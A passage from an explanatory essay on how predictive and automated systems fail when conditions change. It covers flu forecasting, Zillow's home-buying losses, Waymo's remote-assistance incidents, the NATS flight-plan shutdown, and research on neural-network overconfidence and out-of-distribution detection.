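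This calculation exaggerates the odds, because errors carried over from one week to the next. A trivial bias of 1% could also produce a long run of overestimates. A monitor should therefore track the size of the errors as well as their direction, and an overshoot of more than 50% is large.

The errors were also easier to correct because they persisted. A model that combined Google's estimates with older CDC data and Google's own recent errors was wrong by 0.23 percentage points on average, compared with 0.49 for Google's estimates alone and 0.31 for a projection from the older CDC data.

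Changes to Google's search engine probably contributed to the overestimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Google knew when it made each change, so it could have compared its flu estimates with the CDC's after each one. But it reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone, so the comparison would have had to be automatic.

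*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes a redesign that Google announced after the 2012–13 season, partly to reduce the effect of unusual media attention. As the title indicates, Lazer and colleagues were not convinced that the redesign had solved the problem.

### Slow outcomes at Zillow Offers

Errors took much longer to appear at Zillow Offers, through which the US property website Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes, because it had to predict sale prices months ahead. In October 2021 Zillow announced it would sign no more purchase contracts that year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, it said in its shareholder letter that it would close the business. It also wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow's chief executive,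 Rich Barton, said home prices had proved much less predictable than the company had anticipated.

The intervals that Zillow's software gave for future sale prices are not public, so the entry for internal confidence is "unknown". The write-down shows that the company recognised the error by early November, but not when staff could first have noticed it.

Suppose a company buys 100 homes a month, takes five months to renovate and sell each one, and has a model that begins to overestimate prices in June. The first of those homes sells in November, by which time the company has overpaid for 500. Checking how often sale prices fell within the model's intervals would measure the problem reliably, but too late to prevent most of the loss. Comparing the model's predictions each week with the prices of similar homes sold by others would be less accurate, because no two homes are the same, but it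 could warn the company within weeks.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

Financial models can be scored against actual results every trading day. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, attributed heavy losses at one of the bank's hedge funds to "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the typical size of daily movements, so the remark implies that prices had moved 25 times as far as usual.

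In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often large daily losses should occur if losses follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. The chance of a daily loss of at least *k* standard deviations is the area under the curve beyond *k*. Dividing one by that chance gives the expected number of trading days between such losses, and dividing the result by about 250, the number of trading days in a year, converts it to years.

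| Loss in standard deviations | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 trading days |
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 13,932 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years |

The universe is less than 14 billion years old, so the last figure is much stronger evidence that the model is wrong than that the loss was bad luck. Even a five-standard-deviation loss would cast serious doubt on the model. Suppose a bank is 99% sure that its bell curve is right, and the only alternative is a model in which a loss that large happens once in ten years. By Bayes' theorem, one day with such a loss should reduce the bank's confidence in the bell curve to about 7%.

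At least two partners at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, called its loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares this to measuring a table with an unreliable ruler, where the result may reflect the ruler's errors more than the table's size.

Dowd and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the objection that real losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are much more common than on a bell curve. They call it irrelevant because the chance would remain tiny even if it were 10^100 times greater. But under Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed distribution, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be extraordinary if the days were independent, but turbulent days tend to come together. The calculation is therefore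 strong evidence against a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation, but it does not show that every model would have given the losses a negligible probability.

A bank that tracked its recent errors would have had a warning after the first day. Suppose it calculates its standard deviation from the last 20 days, and the most recent day had a move of 25 standard deviations. The recalculated standard deviation will be 5.7 times as large, so a second move of the same size will count as only 4.4 standard deviations. Several 25-standard-deviation moves in a row are possible only if the standard deviation stays nearly the same, although Viniar may have been comparing the losses with calmer times.

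The wider interval would have come too late for the first loss. It might have helped with later ones, but a fund that sells large positions in a falling market pushes prices down further. Whether the fund's models had shown any sign of uncertainty before the first day is unknown.

### Storms stronger than the training data

Weather forecasts are also checked against outcomes within days, but their errors on ordinary days may be a poor guide to their errors in unprecedented storms. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* uses "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. AI weather models learn from that record, whereas conventional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere.

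In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, either worldwide or in a single ocean basin, and tested the resulting versions on category 5 storms. The version trained without any strong cyclones forecast global weather about as well as one trained on all the data, but it could not accurately forecast the strongest storms. Versions missing strong cyclones from only one basin had some skill in that basin, presumably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

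Monitoring recent errors would not have revealed this weakness, because the model's everyday forecasts were normal. FourCastNet also gave a single forecast with no interval. The starting conditions would not necessarily have looked unusual either, because a category 5 storm usually begins as a weak one. A novelty detector that checked the storm's strength could respond only once the storm had outgrown the training data, when much of the lead time would be gone. A physics-based model that predicted a much stronger storm offered the best chance of an earlier warning.

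Evidence from real weather records is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would occur and how extreme they would be (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026). Wessel, Spuler and colleagues object that such comparisons mostly involve AI models that give a single forecast (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, 2026). These models are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance of 30°C and a 10% chance of 40°C, the average is 31°C, which hides the possibility of a record.

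Newer AI models give a range of outcomes instead. They run the forecast many times with small variations, and the spread of the results indicates the model's internal confidence. Meteorologists also call this set of runs an ensemble, although it may come from a single model. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using heat records over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than any run of the physics-based ensemble predicted. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the share was 9% to 17%.

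These percentages include only cases in which a record occurred, so they do not measure calibration. A fairer comparison is between how many records each ensemble predicted and how many occurred. In forecasts made three days ahead, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted. A statistical correction based on past errors reduced the physics-based ensemble's complete misses to 9–16%, but it overcorrected, and records occurred only 0.72 times as often as the corrected ensemble predicted.

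An AI model's intervals can remain reliable for local heat records. Such records are a weaker test than an unprecedented storm, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, where the model could have learned from it.

Results for tropical cyclones are less encouraging. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength, although the training data may have included storms just as strong. For the 2025 storms, they compared 49 runs per model. If an ensemble of that size is well calibrated, the true wind speed should exceed all 49 runs about one time in 50. For WeatherNext 2 and another AI model, the true wind speed fell outside the range of the runs too often, which means the ensembles were too narrow. It was above the range more often than below, so the forecast winds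 tended to be too weak. The physics-based ensemble was too wide on the same storms.

WeatherNext 2 still forecast storm position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues could compare. Good calibration on a storm's path therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on its strength, and anyone monitoring recent errors should score the two separately.

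Larger ensembles could make rare outcomes easier to see. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a model that can produce 1,000 runs, and reports that these capture rare events better than the usual 50. If a model gives a disastrous wind speed a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 independent runs will contain it, but almost no chance that all of 1,000 will miss it. More runs cannot help if the model has learned to give such a wind no chance. A forecaster could then compare the AI model's forecast with a physics-based one, but would have to decide how much disagreement justifies a warning, because the AI model is often more accurate at predicting a storm's path.

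## Cases in which the system did stop or ask for help

Many of the failures described so far had a usable warning that nothing acted on, such as the disagreement between the two vanes on the 737 MAX. Four documented cases show how an obvious remedy, making the system stop or ask for help whenever it has such a warning, can still go wrong. Like accident reports, these cases cannot show how often this happens.

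### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

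The request for help met every test for a usable warning. The car had correctly stopped, in daylight and clear weather, and could have stayed where it was until the bus left. The agent's answer led it to move when it should have waited.

The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. The agent answered "No" to a two-part question, so the answer does not show whether the agent misjudged the bus or its signals. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither explanation looks likely. The Waymo agents who need no US licence work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The typical delay between a car and Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the bus is standing still, although the delay may have been longer this time.

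Waymo told the senator's office that its software can reject an agent's suggestion. But software that asks a question because it is unsure is badly placed to recognise a wrong answer. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and its helper is right 98% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' theorem reduces that chance to

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

Given the helper's answer, the signals are probably off, but there is still about a one in six chance that they are on. If the helper is right only 90% of the time, that chance rises to 50%. Both figures are far too high to justify driving past children when the alternative is a short wait. The car could therefore treat the answer as evidence and still wait until the stop arms folded in. A second agent's opinion would also help, unless the same unclear image misled both agents.

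Waymo's earlier incidents with school buses had a different cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software update had caused some cars that were stopping for a bus to drive on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and had corrected the software in all affected cars by 17 November 2025. That correction could not prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer two months later. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. The review will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

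### The blackout in San Francisco

Three weeks before the Austin incident, Waymo's cars sent its remote staff more questions than they could answer in time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer.

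In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours after they began to fail at noon. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose well above normal and answers took longer, so some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

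SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes the effects on emergency services. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered an immobilised Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a crew on its way to a fire in Chinatown. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders about that car at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor was meanwhile texting Waymo's chief executive about a car in the way of a fire truck.

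City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in about five hours and spent most of those calls on hold. So the blackout overloaded both the help desk for the cars and the hotline for people trying to get past them. Stalled Waymos also blocked public transport in at least seven places, in one case for 41 minutes.

The backlog of requests does not explain every obstruction. Firefighters had to move a Waymo near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., hours before the surge. SFMTA also warns that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the blackout. It does not say what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

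### Why the help desk was overwhelmed

A remote assistance team with enough staff for ordinary days can still fail when many cars become unsure for the same reason. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned would disclose how often their cars need help, so the other figures in this calculation are invented.

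Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request occupies an agent for two minutes. The fleet then sends 1,500 requests an hour, while 70 agents can answer 2,100. If the cars ask independently, the hourly total has a standard deviation of √1,500, or about 39. Demand would have to rise more than 15 standard deviations above its average to exceed capacity, so 70 agents seem to be more than enough.

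Now suppose a blackout affects 800 of the cars, and each of these asks once every half hour:

- The 800 affected cars send 1,600 requests an hour.
- The other 2,200 cars still send 1,100.
- The total of 2,700 exceeds the desk's capacity by 600 an hour.
- After 15 minutes, about 150 requests are waiting. The desk answers 35 a minute, so a new request waits more than four minutes.

The queue then keeps growing. Waiting cars cannot ask for help again, which slows the growth, but they can block other cars, which then need help too. Each car asks only twice an hour, which is unremarkable on its own. The estimate of 15 standard deviations was wrong because it assumed independence, as did the estimate that two aircraft sensors would almost never fail together.

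In this example, 90 agents would be enough, but a larger blackout or an earthquake would require many more, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

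The order in which agents answer requests also affects the delay. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Smith, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If one car holds up five more, an agent who answers those five first achieves nothing. Smith suspects that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which can make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo later told city officials that it had created a form of triage.

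When many cars have low confidence for the same reason, they often need the same answer. Much of what agents had to confirm in San Francisco was that the signals were out, which someone could have established once for the whole area. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out for its cars, which reduces the number of requests. But cars will also enter more dark junctions without a human check. Waymo introduced those checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and if the software misjudges some kind of junction, fewer people will be in a position to notice.

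Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. On 20 December, such an alert could have gone off around 5 p.m., almost an hour before the company suspended its service. The surge was visible only across the fleet, just as the change in sepsis alerts during the pandemic was visible only across many patients. A count of dead signals might have given a warning hours earlier, because the first ones appeared at noon.

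It is too early to say whether these changes are enough. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded again after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, but it attributes this to heavy traffic and does not mention a backlog of requests.

### One flight plan stops a national system

In the UK, air-traffic control software once responded to doubt about a single flight by ceasing to process all flights. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to work out where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace, so that it could send that part of the route to controllers. An independent panel reconstructed what happened next in CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024),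 a report for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator:

1. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It then looked for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because a European system had added them later.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
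4. According to the software's result, the flight left UK airspace before entering it. The software treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, so that nothing false could reach the controllers.
5. The backup system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The airline's plan was valid, but the software correctly detected that its own result made no sense. The backup did not help because it processed the plan in the same way. Similarly, the replacement computer on Qantas 72 had the same gap in its algorithm as the first.

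Engineers then had to find the cause while other staff entered flight plans by hand. The software's log recorded when it had stopped but not which plan was responsible, according to NATS, the company that runs the service. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the software typically handled 800 in a busy hour. NATS restricted the number of flights and restored the software six hours after it had stopped. It concluded that contacting the manufacturer earlier would probably have shortened the failure.

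The panel found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

The reason to stop completely was that software that produces an impossible route may have a fault that affects other routes, and a false route could endanger an aircraft. But the backup's failure on the same plan within seconds was strong evidence that the plan had triggered both failures. If the first system had recorded which plan it was working on, the backup could have set that plan aside and continued with the rest. Staff already corrected a small number of rejected plans by hand each day, so one more would have added almost no work.

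NATS describes the combination of features in the flight plan as extremely difficult to predict, and the software had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without causing a delay. The software's specification included a step that would have dealt with the problem, but the manufacturer accidentally left it out of the code. Even without that step, the failure would have been minor if the software could have rejected one plan without shutting down.

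### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A system that can reject individual cases avoids this kind of shutdown, but someone still has to deal with every case it rejects. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the software checked the photographs for damage that can lead to blindness. If a photograph's quality was too poor, the software rejected it without grading it.

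In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics took photographs in poor conditions, and only two of the 11 had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken to help patients' pupils widen. If each patient needs one usable image per eye and rejections are independent, 38% of patients would have at least one image rejected. The true share is probably closer to 21%, because a bright room affects the images of both eyes.

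The nurses saw a flag when the software rejected an image, and could then take another photograph or refer the patient to an eye specialist. A referral could mean a journey to another facility and a day off work. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected images they thought they could read themselves, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study to spare them unnecessary trouble.

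Rejecting blurred images was reasonable, since a false "no disease" result could lead to a patient losing their sight. But the study's rules required patients with rejected images to be referred, even though a rejection was not evidence of disease. The team later changed one of its protocols so that a specialist reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before any referral. This took some of the specialist's time but spared patients a journey if the specialist could reach a decision from the images.

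### What a flag needs in order to help

Flagging a case helps only if someone can judge it better than the system can and has time to respond, if there is enough capacity to handle all the flags that arrive together, and if the system can wait in a safe state. The longer it can wait safely, the less capacity is needed. Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so most patients can wait days for a specialist's opinion, but a taxi stopped in a junction can block an ambulance within minutes. If Waymo's cars had been able to pull over before asking for help, the same backlog of requests would mainly have delayed their passengers.

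Some systems cannot wait for help. When the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected, the crew had to fly the aircraft while they worked out what was wrong. The Cruise taxi could have waited, but it moved off before remote staff could assess the scene.

Extra time and staff are of little use if the helper gives the wrong answer. The car in Austin had a safe place to wait and an agent who was free to reply, but the agent answered wrongly and the car passed the bus. Designers therefore need to measure how often helpers are right, especially in the unusual cases that systems refer to them. A helper who is right on 99% of ordinary questions may do much worse on those cases.

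Whether a state is safe also depends on whose safety designers consider. A Waymo that stopped at a dark junction protected its passengers from a collision but put the people waiting for the ambulance and the fire crew at risk.

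## Theory and controlled tests of confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Controlled tests can answer the kinds of questions that the log of the Tempe crash cannot, such as whether Uber's software would also have kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg in daylight, or how often it did so when nobody was in danger. Researchers run one model on thousands of inputs with known answers, change one condition at a time, and count how often a signal appears when the model is right and when it is wrong. These tests are less realistic than a crash log, since most use stored images or records. Researchers can also prove mathematically how a type of model must behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

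### Why confidence can grow away from the data

Suppose a fish market trains a logistic model to tell salmon from trout by length. The training fish are 30 to 70 cm long. The model computes a score, *t* = 0.2 × (length − 50), and converts it into a probability of salmon with the formula used earlier for patients, 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

| Length | Score | Probability of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0 | 50% |
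| 60 cm | 2 | 88% |
| 70 cm | 4 | 98% |
| 100 cm | 10 | 99.995% |

If someone leaves a one-metre plank on the conveyor belt, the model will classify it as a salmon with 99.995% confidence, which is higher than its confidence for any fish in the training data. Longer fish in the training data were more likely to be salmon, and the formula extends this trend indefinitely. This can happen even if the model is perfectly calibrated for fish between 30 and 70 cm.

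As in the tests on patient records, confidence depends on the distance from the dividing line, which is at 50 cm here, not on the distance from the nearest training example. A 50 cm fish gets the lowest possible confidence even if the training data contain hundreds like it.

This kind of model can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, but it is not always. If the model also used weight, for example, a strange combination of length and weight could leave the score near zero, and confidence low, even if the combination was far from any real fish.

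### The same effect in neural networks

Many neural networks consist of *ReLU* units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain about nearly any input if it is scaled up far enough. The proof has four steps:

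1. Each unit is either on or off, so the network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, the score for each class is a linear function of the input.
2. Multiplying an input by a growing number, α, moves it outwards in a straight line. The regions are finite in number and have no dents, so the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, the score for each class changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the class with the highest rate and the others therefore grows without limit.
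4. When the network converts the scores into probabilities, the growing gap pushes the probability of the leading class towards 100%.

For example, suppose two classes have scores that rise by 0.3 and 0.1 for each unit of α in the outermost region. Ignoring any constant difference, the gap between the scores is 2 at α = 10, which gives 88% confidence, and 10 at α = 50, which gives 99.995%.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear function, apart from a constant, in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate. Most importantly, it assumes that inputs can grow without limit. A typing error can make a laboratory value enormous, but the theorem does not directly apply to images because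 a pixel cannot be brighter than white.

Rescaling the scores does not solve the problem. *Temperature scaling*, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all scores by a constant chosen using data with known answers. In the example, dividing by five reduces the gap at α = 50 from 10 to 2 and the confidence from 99.995% to 88%, but at α = 250 the confidence is back to 99.995%. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different network architecture could prevent this.

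Some architectures become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to the class scores, and its contribution fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is near zero, so with ten classes each gets a probability of about 10%. Confident error far from the data is therefore specific to certain popular designs. When Hein and colleagues wrote, finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee was an open problem.

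### Training a network to be less confident

The theorem requires unlimited inputs, which images are not, so the researchers tested networks on images directly. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats, ships and trucks, and then measured the networks' average confidence in their top answer for other images.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with added noise images |
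|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same ten kinds | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Photographs of other kinds of things | 76% | 76% |
| Random noise, slightly blurred | 82.5% | 10% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |

With ordinary training, the network's confidence was lower on house numbers than on familiar photographs, so it gave some indication that an input was unfamiliar. But the two ranges overlapped so much that a threshold low enough to accept 95% of familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers, none of which the network could label correctly.

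The last column is for a network that Hein and colleagues trained partly on noise images. They altered each noise image to raise the network's confidence as far as possible, then trained the network to spread its confidence on the altered images evenly over the ten classes. Its error rate on familiar photographs was 8.4%, against 8.9% with ordinary training. Its confidence fell to the minimum on noise and dropped sharply on house numbers.

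The additional training made no difference, however, on photographs of other things, which resemble the original training photographs much more than noise does. This suggests that such training may not help with novel conditions in practice, because they usually resemble ordinary ones in most respects. A woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, for example, looks much more like a normal street scene than like random noise.

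### Calibration as conditions get worse

Unfamiliar conditions often arrive gradually, as when fog thickens or a lens gets dirty. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as images become more distorted. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities, and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. Their main measure was the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and only 70 are right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

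Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions intensified. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated confidence on undistorted images, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew considerably on heavily distorted ones. Even there, temperature scaling still did better than no correction. Good calibration on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration after a shift.

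The most reliable method at higher intensities of distortion was an *ensemble* of ten networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The ensemble's confidence is the average of the networks' probabilities, so disagreement can lower it. If three networks give an answer probabilities of 99%, 99% and 30%, the average is 76%. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium to high distortion, so the ensemble's extra reliability did not come just from its greater size. Five networks gave most of the benefit.

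Averaging the networks' confidence can reveal uncertainty only when the networks disagree. If all three wrongly give 99%, the ensemble does too. This may be why ensembles did less well on patient records than on distorted photographs.

The researchers also tested the methods on handwritten digits that were rotated or shifted sideways. Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, was the least accurate on normal digits, but it gave much better probabilities on heavily shifted ones and was wrong with high confidence much less often. Someone who chose a method by its accuracy on normal digits would have rejected it. Most methods still gave high confidence on images that were not digits.

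The image networks in this experiment had 20 and 50 layers, and the ranking of methods may not hold for newer, much larger models. But the experiment shows that a model calibrated on familiar data can lose that calibration under a shift, so anyone who relies on a newer model's confidence needs to measure its calibration under shifts too.

### Why recalibration cannot pick out the error

A system that escalates when its confidence is low needs its wrong answers to have lower confidence than its right ones. Recalibration may not help. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) points out that recalibration stretches or compresses the scores without changing their order.

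Suppose a two-class model gives a wrong answer 94% confidence and a right answer 80%. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 reduces these to 80% and 67%. The new numbers may be better calibrated on average, but any threshold that sends the wrong answer to a person will also send the right one. Lahoti and colleagues show a network that, on a set of clothing images, gave 94% confidence to a wrong label and less to a correct one. The training data had hardly any garments like the one the network misclassified.

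Their alternative is a separate model, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts the classifier's errors from the inputs. They train it on the original training examples, labeled by whether the classifier got each one wrong. The risk score combines the predicted chance of an error with the ensemble's uncertainty. The ensemble can therefore assign a high risk to a high-confidence answer from the classifier, which recalibration alone cannot do.

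The researchers report that this method predicted failures better than the alternatives they tested, including under distribution shift. But the trees learn from the same examples as the classifier, so in a region with no training data they have no examples of its errors, and the risk score can rise only if the trees disagree. They plausibly will, but they could also agree, just as several networks can share an overconfident answer. The method is better suited to errors that leave a pattern in the training data, such as those made by a classifier that is too simple for part of its task.

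### What a novelty detector can learn

A novelty detector has to learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, because it has no unfamiliar ones to train on. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if a method's results approach the best achievable as the number of familiar examples grows, for any unfamiliar data within a specified range.

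If familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, no method can in general learn from the training data how to minimize detection errors. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and half of unfamiliar ones fall in the same zone, and the detector must accept or reject the whole zone. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, rejecting the zone misclassifies 9.9% of inputs and accepting it misclassifies 0.5%. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, rejecting it misclassifies 5% and accepting it misclassifies 25%. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be, which the training data don't show.

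Detection is not always possible even when the two kinds of data are completely separate. If the navigation app's data include mornings at 2, 9 and 16°C, a morning at 12°C could be an ordinary one that has not occurred yet or the first of an unfamiliar kind. More data make the gaps smaller, but a finite dataset always leaves some. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, proves that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible for separate distributions when the detector's rules have limited flexibility, as those of ordinary neural networks do, and the number of possible inputs is infinite.

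Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that separation alone is not enough to make detection learnable, even with unlimited flexibility. But they prove that detection is learnable if unfamiliar data always lie more than some known distance from familiar data. If that distance is 5°C, the app can accept every temperature within 5°C of one in its records. This range, currently −3 to 21°C, will grow to cover all ordinary mornings and will never include an unfamiliar one.

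Real temperatures have no such gap between ordinary and unusual values, so someone would have to choose the distance by judgment. The number of examples needed is another obstacle. Ten temperature bands are easy to fill with data, but ten measurements with ten bands each have ten billion combinations. Real data fall into only a small share of those combinations, which is one reason detectors can work at all.

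Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues expect detectors to work on images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style, but advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. A hospital or carmaker therefore can't assume that a detector with a good benchmark score will recognise its own unfamiliar cases.

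The theorems concern detectors that learn from familiar examples. They do not rule out checks based on other knowledge, for example that the two vanes on a Boeing 737 should give similar readings, or that an aircraft in flight cannot be eight feet below the ground. These checks need no examples of the fault, but they work only where someone knows a relationship that should hold.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

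Even a perfect novelty detector would not be a perfect error detector. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's *scope* as all the inputs it handles correctly, which can include unfamiliar inputs and exclude familiar ones. They argue that a monitor should be judged by whether it rejects wrong answers, since that is its purpose.

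They illustrate the difference by brightening photographs from CIFAR-10. One network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. It is unclear at which level the images become unfamiliar. If the purpose is to stop errors, a detector that rejected every image at the lowest level would be wrong about four times out of five.

Suppose a camera takes 9,000 normal photographs and 1,000 at the middle level of brightness, and a detector identifies the brightened ones perfectly. At the accuracies above:

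- The network makes 567 errors on normal photographs and 448 on brightened ones.
- The detector rejects all 1,000 brightened photographs and so stops 448 of the 1,015 errors, or 44%.
- It also rejects 552 correct answers.

A perfect novelty detector would thus stop fewer than half of the errors, and more than half of its rejections would be unnecessary. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitoring methods in 54 scenarios and found that excellent novelty detection could give a false impression of safety. Comparing the detectors on novelty detection also failed to identify the one that caught errors best.

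*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a network usually misclassifies some of its training examples. A monitor built on all the training data will treat these examples as safe. Guérin and colleagues built better monitors by removing the misclassified examples first.

Their argument shows that a monitor should be evaluated against the model's errors, but novelty still matters. Identifying errors requires correct answers for the test images, and nobody has those for conditions that have not occurred yet. Engineers who test a monitor in fog and sunshine learn how well it catches errors in those conditions, not in snow. Novelty detection can flag the snow, which gives them a reason to collect correct answers and check the model's accuracy, as with X-rays from a new hospital.

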